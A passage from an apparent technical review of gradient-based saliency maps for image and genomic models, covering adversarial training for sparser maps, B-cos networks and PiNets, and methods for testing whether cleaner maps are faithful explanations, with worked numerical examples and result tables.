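In *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) use the duality in reverse, choosing a penalty on the gradient and then deriving the limit on δ that produces it.

They object to sparsifying a finished map because it makes the map less faithful. In their example, sparsification reduced fidelity by more than 82%, as measured by a deletion test with the plain gradient map as the reference. That example is extreme. On average, sparsifying plain gradient maps reduced fidelity by 3% after 20 removal steps, 19% after 50 and 36% after 100. The sparse version of MoreauGrad had 11% to 46% lower fidelity than SmoothGrad.

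The group-sparse version divides the image into patches and limits the length of the change within each patch. The matching penalty is ε times the sum of the lengths of the patches' gradients. For two patches of two pixels each, the gradients (3, 4 | 0, 0) and (3, 0 | 0, 4) have the same sum of absolute values, 7, but their group penalties are 5ε and 7ε. Training therefore favours the gradient that sits in a single patch, which should give more connected maps.

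The elastic-net version penalises

ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂²

This penalty results when the search for δ leaves changes of up to ε₁ per pixel unpenalized and penalizes larger changes increasingly. With both constants at 0.01, the penalty is 0.32 for (3, 4) and 0.30 for (5, 0), so it favors sparsity less strongly than before, but the squared term should make the choice of pixels more stable.

Gong and colleagues trained EfficientNet, a convolutional network, on Imagenette. They measured sparsity with the Gini coefficient. To test the pixel ranking, they removed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, retrained a network on each set of images and compared the accuracies. The difference in accuracy is called DiffROAR, and a larger value indicates a better ranking.

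| Training | Gini (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
| Bound on each pixel, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| Bound on each pixel, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Group-sparse, ε = 0.10 | 50.1 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Group-sparse, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

Gong and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as zero or minor, which fits the weak settings but not the strong ones. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.10 made the maps sparser but lowered accuracy by more than 11 points and worsened the pixel ranking. The strongest group-sparse setting ranked pixels worse than ordinary training did.

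To test stability, they trained pairs of networks from different random starts and exchanged about a tenth of the training images. Adversarial training made each pair's attribution maps much more alike, and the elastic net did best. This reduces the noise from random initialisation. The maps also changed less when an image was altered to disturb them.

One set of artificial images had ground truth. Each image contained a background, a region showing where the object was, and a smaller feature that identified its class. When only the identifying feature counted as correct, the bound on each pixel raised precision (the share of highlighted pixels that were correct) from 16% to 31% and recall (the share of correct pixels that were highlighted) from 44% to 65%. When all three regions were scored separately, both measures fell because the training also suppressed the scores that showed the object's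 location. Whether the map improved therefore depends on whether it should show that location.

A weighted version can also use knowledge about particular images. Gong and colleagues used photographs of 200 kinds of bird and records of where experts had looked. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of the map and the experts' gaze, which measures only plausibility, rose from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted penalty on the gradient's length left the overlap almost unchanged. The duality supports only reducing the scores of unimportant pixels. To raise the scores of important ones, the researchers moved those pixels in the direction that lowers the loss, a step they justify by its results.

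### A theorem about sparsity

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) proves a more rigorous version of the argument for two-class problems and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The training objective adds two terms to the prediction loss. One, scaled by ε, measures how far the output can move towards the wrong class within the bound. The other, scaled by λ, penalises large network weights.

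The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at suitable rates. For example, n training examples could go with n hidden units and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), so a million examples would give ε = 0.01. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss (strictly, a subsequence of them does). If several classifiers tie, the limit is one that minimises

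E‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α[f]

where [f] measures how large the weights must be to represent the function f, and α is the limit of λ/ε. For a linear classifier with weights w, this is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. With α = 1, the weights (3, 4) cost 7 + 5 = 12 and (5, 0) cost 5 + 5 = 10, so the sparse classifier would win a tie.

Nobody has a comparable theory for ordinary deep networks. The objective also matches standard adversarial training only for particular loss functions, and the penalty on the weights has to shrink at the same rate as ε.

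The theorem is also limited because the gradient term only breaks ties between equally good classifiers. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is strictly convex, and the theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the input region. Only one classifier is then best, so in the limit there is no tie for the gradient term to break. With cross-entropy, the sparsity of real networks has to come from finite data and a bound above zero, which the theorem doesn't cover.

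For their experiments on such networks, Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds for each bound and also examined existing ResNet50 models trained on ImageNet. Larger bounds gave gradients with a smaller sum of absolute values and a larger share of scores near zero. Even small bounds that left accuracy close to that of ordinary training had this effect.

The share of scores below a fixed threshold depends on the scale of the map, as total variation does, so the researchers also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. It is 0.03 for both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) but 1 for (5, 0). Hoyer sparsity also rose with the bound on each pixel, but not when they limited the total length of the change or only increased the penalty on the weights. This is good evidence that the bound on each pixel causes the sparsity, as the worked example suggests.

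### Adding smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) that adversarial training can make a map less stable relative to the network's output. Their measure, Relative Output Stability, divides the change in the map by the change in the output, and lower values are better. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for plain gradient maps. The measure is hard to interpret here because adversarial training makes the output change less. If the map changes as much as before but the output changes half as much, the ratio doubles.

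Their remedy adds a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. The block blurs each feature map (the grid of values that a convolution produces), mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The idea is that abrupt variation inside the network makes the gradient change quickly. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), they show that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most

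max|H″| × ‖w‖² × r

so lower curvature H″ and smaller weights both make the map more stable.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy, Imagenette (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Gini, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Relative Output Stability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |

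Smoothing kept most of the sparsity and recovered some of the lost stability, but on all three datasets plain gradient maps still scored worse on this stability measure than after ordinary training. The smoothed networks had the most stable maps when random noise was added to the input. Results were mixed on a faithfulness test that removes the highest-ranked pixels. The score for plain gradient maps rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on Imagenette, but the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. All these comparisons use images that all three networks classified correctly, so they leave out cases in which adversarial training caused an error.

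Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students rated how sufficient the explanation was at 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. They rated their trust in the classification at 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When asked to pick the most comprehensible map, 58% chose the smoothed network's, 27% the adversarial network's and 15% the ordinary one's.

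These ratings measure plausibility. The study used pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the smoothed networks make about twice as many errors as the ordinary ones. The students therefore trusted the classifications of the less accurate networks more, presumably because their maps looked better.

### B-cos networks

Another way to get a readable map is to change the calculation in each layer. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced such a design, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to most common image classifiers.

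An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, w · x. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then computes

(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where the cosine measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. Take B = 2 and the input (3, 4), which has length 5. Weights of (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.6 with this input and give 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point exactly along the input and give 5, the highest output any unit can produce for it. Training rewards large outputs for the correct class, so the weights come to resemble patterns in that class's images.

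For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number that rescales the weights. Each layer therefore acts as a matrix that depends on its input, and multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix for the whole network:

f(x) = W(x) x

Suppose the first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has one unit with weights (0.6, 0.8). For the input (3, 4), the first layer outputs 1.8 and 3.2, and the second outputs 3.61. The two layers' combined weights are (0.357, 0.634). Multiplying them by the input gives contributions of 1.07 and 2.54, which add up to 3.61. The contributions add up to the output because the convolutional versions have no biases. Vision transformers also receive learned codes for each patch's position, so their input contributions don't account for the entire output.

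The sum is exact, but it doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in the input. In the unit with weights (1, 0), the second feature contributes 0 to the output of 1.8, but setting that feature to 0 would raise the output to 3 because the input would then point along the weights. The contribution map treats the cosine factor as fixed, much as DAVE treats attention. The plain gradient includes the input's effect on the cosine factor, so it is (0.98, −0.29) here, compared with weights of (0.6, 0) in the B-cos map.

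Böhle and colleagues tested the maps on grids of nine photographs from different classes, measuring what share of each class's positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. A B-cos ResNet50 scored 90.2%. Integrated gradients scored 57.5% on the same network and 26.9% on an ordinary ResNet50. The researchers blurred almost all the maps before scoring them, so these figures don't describe the raw maps.

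The loss in accuracy depends on the architecture. On ImageNet, the B-cos ResNet50 reached 75.9%, only 0.2 points below the ordinary version. With a longer training schedule the gap was 1.4 points, and for a small ConvNeXt it was 5.0 points. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, but larger transformers lost less than 1 point.

Some B-cos networks learned to use the edges of the image to raise every class's score and the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The attribution maps showed this correctly, which made them hard to read. Denoising the maps would have hidden this behaviour. The researchers instead corrected it by changing the training targets so that the networks would use objects mainly as evidence for the right class.

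More recent work applies the design to other kinds of explanation. *FaCT* (2025) combines it with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find recognisable concepts inside a network. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) apply it to graphs in *B-cos GNNs*. For a molecule, for example, the map assigns a contribution to each atom. They report better agreement with known patterns than earlier methods achieved, with small losses in accuracy.

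### PiNets

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make the map the last step before the prediction. Their PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks) produce a coefficient πᵢ for every input feature and compute

ŷ = a + b Σ πᵢ(x) zᵢ

where a and b are constants and zᵢ is a feature that people can interpret, such as a pixel's brightness. With a = 0, b = 1, coefficients of 0, 0.9 and 0.8, and pixel values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the prediction is 0 + 0.45 + 0.8 = 1.25. A B-cos network also reduces to a weighted sum, but only after one has combined all its layers.

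A map can be uninformative even when the prediction is built from it. For example, a network could compute the answer, 6, internally and then give each of four pixels with the value 1 a coefficient of 1.5. The sum would be correct, but the map would show nothing. Lobet and Chiaromonte found a similar problem with a simple decoder, the part that turns the network's internal features into coefficients. The network detected triangles in artificial images accurately, but its map located them hardly better than chance. A convolutional decoder, which has to preserve spatial structure, gave much better maps.

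Even then, the coefficients can highlight one part of an image but depend on another. A map could highlight a cat because the network detected the litter box beside it. Lobet and Chiaromonte test for this by multiplying the image by its map and running the network again on the result. Penalizing differences between the first and second maps during training made the predictions more consistent, as did averaging several PiNets.

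These networks predicted about as accurately as the ordinary ones but took roughly twice as long to train. Without tuning, PiNets with a convolutional decoder located the triangles better than Grad-CAM, the only other method compared. After the researchers tuned a threshold for each method against the true locations, PiNets needed the extra training penalty or averaging to match Grad-CAM. Training on 25 correct maps, 3% of the examples, also improved the explanations substantially.

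In a test on satellite images, a PiNet learned only from the total numbers of flooded and dry pixels. Its map overlapped with the true flooded area by 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good for such limited information, given that a similar network trained on the label of every pixel scored 0.332. The PiNet estimated the total flooded area more accurately than that network did.

### A faithful map of a different network

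The central objection to all these methods is that the map is faithful to a different model from the original. Gong and colleagues' map loses no fidelity by their own measure, because it is the exact gradient of the new network. But someone who wants to know why the original network gave an answer may learn more from an imperfect, sparsified map of that network.

Two networks must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. On Imagenette, the ordinary network of Bhusal and colleagues classified 96.3% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 70.8%, so they must give different answers on at least 25.5%. Woerl and colleagues found that even equally accurate networks can highlight different parts of the same photograph.

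Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, show that one can rewrite many trained networks as B-cos networks with B = 1 and biases without changing any output, but the resulting maps are still hard to read. They then set B to 2, removed the biases and trained the networks further, which gave readable maps but changed the function each network computes. In a ResNet18, the score on the photograph grids rose from 21.4% to 87.6%, and accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, perhaps partly because of the extra training. In a ResNet50 that had started from a stronger training recipe, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

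An attribution map from a retrained copy is therefore not evidence about a network already in use. If a hospital's classifier relies on a mark left by the scanner, a retrained copy might ignore the mark and produce a reassuring map that highlights the tumour. Running the copy alongside the original to explain its answers would make this worse, because doctors would see a map that doesn't show how the answer was produced.

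The objection no longer holds when the new network will make the decisions. A hospital that has not yet installed a classifier can train a B-cos network, test it and deploy it. The map then describes the deployed model, and the hospital can measure any loss of accuracy before anyone relies on the network. A hospital that already has a classifier can convert it instead of training a new one. Arya and colleagues' converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch in as little as one-ninth of the time. The replacement still needs its own tests, and it cannot explain decisions that the old network has already made.

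## Testing whether a cleaner map is a better explanation

A map can be clean because the method found what the network relies on or because it hid detail that the network uses, and the two kinds of map can look alike. Researchers therefore compare maps with the model's output, with maps of a scrambled model, with maps of slightly altered inputs, and with data in which they know where the signal is. These comparisons measure different things, and a bad map can do well on several of them.

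### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion scores are areas under two curves. To draw the deletion curve, one replaces pixels with a neutral value, such as grey, from the highest-scoring pixel to the lowest, and records the class score after each step. The insertion curve starts with a grey image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

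For example, the function f = 0.6x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ does not depend on a fourth feature, x₄. All four features equal 1, and deleting one sets it to 0. Deleting them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the outputs 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, starting with the output before any deletion. The averages of each pair of successive outputs are 0.7, 0.25, 0.05 and 0, and their mean, 0.25, is the deletion area.

| Order of features | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion |
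|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 1, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.35 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.50 |

The areas under the curves depend only on the order in which a map ranks the features. Scores of (100, 2, 1, 0) give the same areas as the exact contributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), so the curves don't show when a map greatly exaggerates one feature's share.

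A half-grey photograph also looks unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a trained ResNet50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet50 trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 76 points by which the original network's accuracy fell.

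The positions of the grey pixels can also distort a network's output. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network on a photograph of a bird. The network gave "bird" a probability of at least 99% and "frog" at most 0.001%. They then searched for a set of pixels to keep that would favour "frog", and raised its insertion area to 0.71. A high insertion score therefore isn't proof that the highlighted pixels caused the network's original answer.

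Gupta and colleagues propose scoring maps for wrong labels as well as right ones. Completeness is the insertion area for a label divided by the probability the network gave that label on the full image, up to a maximum of 1. In one example, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and a map had an insertion area of 0.43, so its completeness was 0.64. Soundness is the probability divided by the insertion area, with very small probabilities raised to a minimum value. If a label had a probability of 0.13 and an insertion area of 0.26, soundness would be 0.5.

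Penalising total variation in the mask improved soundness, so a smoothness assumption can make an explanation harder to fake as well as nicer to look at. The penalty is only a partial defence, because the search that produced the "frog" mask already included it.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Removing pixels can lower a network's accuracy by removing information or by making the images unlike those it was trained on. To separate these effects, Hooker and colleagues computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the map found the informative pixels, the new network's accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five ResNet50s for each combination of method, percentage and dataset, using ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs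 of birds.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad averages 15 maps but did worse than a single map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than both the single maps and the random ranking on all three datasets.

The result for SmoothGrad conflicts with the insertion and deletion scores that Muzellec and colleagues measured, in which SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient map. The two tests measure different things, as a small experiment by Hooker and colleagues illustrates. They generated data with 16 features that all contained a shared disturbance, but only four also contained the signal. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that carried no signal. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it stayed level until they began removing the informative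 features.

The original model uses the 12 features as suppressor variables to cancel the disturbance, so its accuracy should fall when they are removed. This counts against Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that the test without retraining gave a bad ranking a good score. The retrained model can cancel the disturbance by combining the four remaining features, so retraining measures what the data contain. Only deletion without retraining is suitable for an audit, because it measures what the existing model depends on, though it still has the problem of unnatural inputs.

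Retraining has its own weaknesses. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map marked every dog perfectly, removing the marked pixels would leave a dog-shaped grey patch, which the new network could easily learn to recognise.

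Removal tests are biased towards blurry maps, which is their most serious weakness for comparing denoising methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports this bias both in removal with retraining and in ROAD, a related test that fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), for example, Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps scored slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the paper's new method, but smoothing the new method's maps closed the gap.

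Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, which may explain the bias. Suppose the first two of four pixels are identical and reveal the label, but the network reads only the first. The faithful map is 1 0 0 0, and a blurred version might be 1 0.5 0 0. Removing the top two pixels in the blurred map removes both copies, so the new network fails. The faithful map ranks the last three pixels equally, so the second copy survives two times out of three. The blurred map scores better because it highlights a pixel that the original network never used. Some of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead may come from the same bias, because squared scores can't alternate in sign and break up a bright area.

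### Randomising the model

A map that explains a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. They compared the maps using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. In a second check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, its maps can't show how the images relate to their labels.

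Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both checks, and SmoothGrad maps changed considerably when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same map no matter how much of the network the researchers randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

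With integrated gradients, the map still showed a recognisable bird after several layers had been randomised, but the signs of the scores changed almost at once. This can happen when a method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values. Suppose the pixel values are (0, 0, 1, 2) and randomising the network changes the gradient from (3, −1, 2, 2) to (−2, 4, −3, −3). The products change from (0, 0, 2, 4) to (0, 0, −3, −6). If the maps show absolute values, they rank the pixels identically, even though the gradient changed sign at every pixel.

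Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images confounds these checks. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. The two maps would then match because of the picture, regardless of which method produced them.

Some tests use tasks in which training should change which part of an image a network uses. In one, each image contained two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label. Maps for an untrained network highlighted both photographs. After training, the plain gradient map and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso. In another task, networks learned to recognise either a digit or a shape drawn next to it, and both methods again highlighted the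 object the network had learned to recognise.

So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld show this with example maps on tasks they built to test it. Someone working with ordinary photographs still can't tell a trained network from a random one by its guided backpropagation map. It is therefore best to run the check on the task at hand, preferably with images that contain more than one object.

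Passing the check proves little, since even a program that turned the network's weights into random static would pass. Any change to the weights would change the static. The check can rule out a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but it can't show that one faithful-looking map is better than another.

### Small changes to the input

To test stability, researchers alter the image slightly, confirm that the prediction stays the same, and measure how much the map changes. The alterations can be random or chosen to disturb the map as much as possible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites two earlier studies that deliberately manipulated maps this way. An unstable map is hard to use because two scans of the same patient might seem to call for different explanations.

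A stable map may still be wrong, because some models do change abruptly. The function max(x₁, x₂) has the gradient (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01). The plain gradient map correctly reverses between these points, because the function switches from one feature to the other. With a noise level of σ = 0.1, SmoothGrad gives about (0.53, 0.47) at the first point and (0.47, 0.53) at the second. These maps are far more stable, but they describe a smoothed version of the function and don't show that the original depends on only one feature near each point.

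### Synthetic images with a known signal

If researchers create the data themselves, they know which pixels carry the signal. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built such a benchmark from grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. The images contain one or both of two shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- The T appears near the top left or the L near the bottom right, added to the background.
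- The shapes appear in the same places, but multiply the background instead.
- One shape appears at a random position and rotation.
- Both shapes appear, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

Each task comes with three backgrounds: independent noise for each pixel, smoothed noise and ImageNet photographs. The smoothed noise creates suppressor variables, because a network can use the noise beside a shape to cancel the noise inside it. Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They tested 16 attribution methods on up to three types of network and kept only images that every suitable network classified correctly.

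One of their measures, importance mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that falls on the shape. If a map gives scores of 4 and 3 to two pixels in the shape and 2 and 1 to two pixels outside it, its accuracy is 7/10. A map that highlights only part of the shape can still have an accuracy of 1, which is fair because the network may need only that part. Another measure is how far the scores would have to move to match the shape, so it penalizes near misses less than distant ones.

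No method was consistently best. Smoothed backgrounds usually made the maps worse, as expected if the networks used suppressors. On two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the attribution methods, although it used no information from the network. Networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

The edge detector's success shows that a map can match the ground truth without explaining the model. The benchmark also counts every score on a suppressor as an error, even if the network relies on that pixel. It therefore measures how well a map identifies features associated with the label, which matters more for scientific discovery than for an audit. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that the shapes in the moving-shapes task stood out more clearly than most objects of interest would in practice.

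### Brain scans with a known signal

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, obtained ground truth from real brain scans of about 45,000 people by changing what the network had to predict. A network trained to predict the volume of one brain structure could estimate it indirectly from head size or from other structures that shrink with age. They therefore summarised the measurements of other structures as a few main patterns, predicted the target volume from those patterns, and kept only the part they could not predict. That remainder should depend on the structure itself.

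To check this, they blanked out the structure in every scan and trained the network again. For the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, the share of variation the network could predict fell from 0.88 to 0.03. It fell to almost zero for most of the ten targets, but only from 0.77 to 0.31 for the brain stem.

The validation had four stages. The networks first predicted these corrected measurements. They then recognised artificial diseases, defined by a high value in one region and a low value in another. Next they predicted the volume of real lesions, whose locations were known for each person. Finally, they predicted age, for which there is no exact ground truth, so the researchers compared the maps with 17 regions known to change with age.

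The table shows results for five of the corrected measurements. A map counted as finding the target if it ranked the correct region among the top three. A false alarm was a very high score more than 2 cm from the target. The table includes one of the several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

| Target | Found by Grad-CAM | Found by SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
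|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 48% | 1% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 98% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 83% | 22% |

SmoothGrad was consistently accurate in the other stages too, and a second network architecture gave the same pattern. This is the best evidence for a denoising method from data with a known signal, but the pattern didn't hold on 7,769 ordinary photographs with outlined objects, where LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. Siegel and colleagues attribute the reversal to design choices that suit photographs, in which objects are large and have sharp edges.

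The researchers denoised all the brain maps further before scoring them. They took absolute values, blurred each map by 4 mm and discarded everything below the 99th percentile. They chose that threshold because it gave nearly all methods their highest scores. Giving each method its own best threshold hardly changed the results, so the choice of threshold probably doesn't explain SmoothGrad's lead. Still, the results are for SmoothGrad followed by a blur and a threshold, so they are weak evidence about the raw maps.

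The blanking test also can't rule out suppressors. In the earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, hiding x₁ makes s impossible to predict, although the original model uses both features. Siegel and colleagues accept that a network may need the rest of the brain to calculate a corrected measurement, so some false alarms could correctly mark what it used. But SmoothGrad would also give high scores to a strong suppressor, and it rarely gave high scores far from the target, so most of LRP's false alarms are probably artefacts.

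### An audit of genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed how researchers test explanations. They collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 and used a language model to extract how each paper applied and checked its explanation methods. One of them checked 100 papers by hand, and the results matched the model's 98% of the time.

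In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method. In nearly half, they relied on looking at the results, and in 2.81% they tested the results in laboratory experiments. Most papers showed one to three successful examples, usually without mentioning whether the method failed on others.

Zhou, Huang and Li ran their own tests on five transcription factors to find out what these habits might conceal. They expected CTCF and MAX to be easy because their binding motifs are long and clear. GATA1 has a short motif of about six bases. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a network could predict their binding from the overall mix of bases without recognising the motif.

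The researchers took three models already trained on large amounts of DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) and trained them further on about 289,000 sequences, keeping one chromosome for testing. They took known binding sites from a database, which gave them more than 88,000 sequences with annotated motifs. They applied five explanation methods: integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) and the categorical Jacobian (which measures how a change at one position alters the model's predictions at the others).

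The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was −0.021. The researchers also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions, dividing the number that two methods shared by the number that appeared in either list. The highest ratio was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. This corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, since 13/27 is 0.48, although Zhou, Huang and Li describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the positions. Some disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, such as the effect of a mutation and the contribution relative to a baseline.

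To test faithfulness, the researchers replaced bases with the neutral letter N, starting with the highest-scoring. For CTCF with Nucleotide Transformer v3, the prediction fell most steeply when in silico mutagenesis supplied the scores. Integrated gradients usually had the best deletion area across the five factors. But for SP1 and TBP, all five methods had deletion areas close to 1, meaning the prediction hardly fell until nearly all the bases had been replaced.

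Finally, they found the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total score in each map and measured how much of it overlapped with the known site. For CTCF, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. For GATA1 and MAX, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so one of the two supposedly easy cases turned out to be hard. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero in the great majority of sequences with every method, yet Nucleotide Transformer v3 predicted binding correctly 87% of the time for SP1 and 85% for TBP. It was still easy to find individual sequences in which a map highlighted the motif perfectly, and a paper showing only those would have looked convincing.

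Zhou, Huang and Li conclude that the mix of bases in the background confounded the explanations. But the maps may have been right, and the models may really have relied on that mix. If the evidence for SP1 is spread over the whole sequence, deleting a few positions can't make the prediction collapse, so even a perfect map would have a poor deletion area. Shuffling the bases within the known motif would help decide between these possibilities, because it destroys the motif but keeps the mix. If the prediction stayed the same, the model wasn't using the motif, and a map that highlighted it would be plausible but wrong.

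### Circular tests

Some tests favour a method because the method assumes or optimises what the test measures. Denoisers have this advantage on smoothness scores such as total variation, expected frequency and LINV. The extreme case is a constant map, which gives every feature the same score for every image and model. It has zero total variation, the best possible smoothness score, but contains no information.

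| Test | Result for a constant map |
|---|---|
| Smoothness | Perfect |
| Stability under small changes | Perfect |
| Insertion and deletion | Same as a random order, since all features tie |
| Randomised weights | Fails, because the map never changes |
| Share of the score on the known signal | Equal to the signal's share of the image |

A real denoiser can also produce a constant map. Suppose a network adds up every other pixel in a row of eight, so that its plain gradient map is 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0. Averaging each score with the one to its right gives 0.5 everywhere. The new map gets a perfect smoothness score but no longer shows which pixels the network uses. Deleting pixels would show the difference. If we delete them in the order given by the original map, the output reaches zero after four deletions. The constant map doesn't rank the pixels, and deleting four at random removes only half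 of the output on average.

Methods that build in prior knowledge have an advantage when the test measures agreement with that knowledge, just as maps with rounded contours do when the objects are compact. If a program copied binding sites from a database into its maps, the maps would overlap with those sites perfectly without the program running any model.

A test of a method that builds in prior knowledge can still be informative if it measures something the method did not assume. Tseng and colleagues used a frequency penalty that specifies roughly how long a motif should be but not where it should be. When their maps matched known binding sites, the match in location was therefore evidence for the maps, but the match in shape was partly due to the penalty.

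Faithfulness scores can also be circular, as Clark and colleagues point out, and they note that one can turn a faithfulness criterion into an explanation method. For example, a search for the mask that lowers the class score most will do well on a deletion curve. The tuning of FORGrad's cut-off raised the same problem. Agreement between methods is not reliable evidence of accuracy either, because blurring two maps in the same way can make them more alike without making either more accurate.

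### A minimum protocol

A fair comparison between a denoised map and one based on prior knowledge needs at least the following steps.

1. Use the same trained network for both maps where possible. If the prior knowledge enters through training, compute raw and denoised maps for both the ordinary and the retrained network, and report the accuracy of each network. Compare each map with a random ranking on its own network, because some networks cope better with missing pixels than others. A deletion area of 0.30 where random order gives 0.50 is a larger improvement than 0.20 where random order gives 0.30.

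2. Choose all settings on data that play no part in the final test. This includes the noise level, filter cut-off, threshold and penalty weight. Try a similar number of settings for each method, so that neither wins merely because someone tuned it more carefully.

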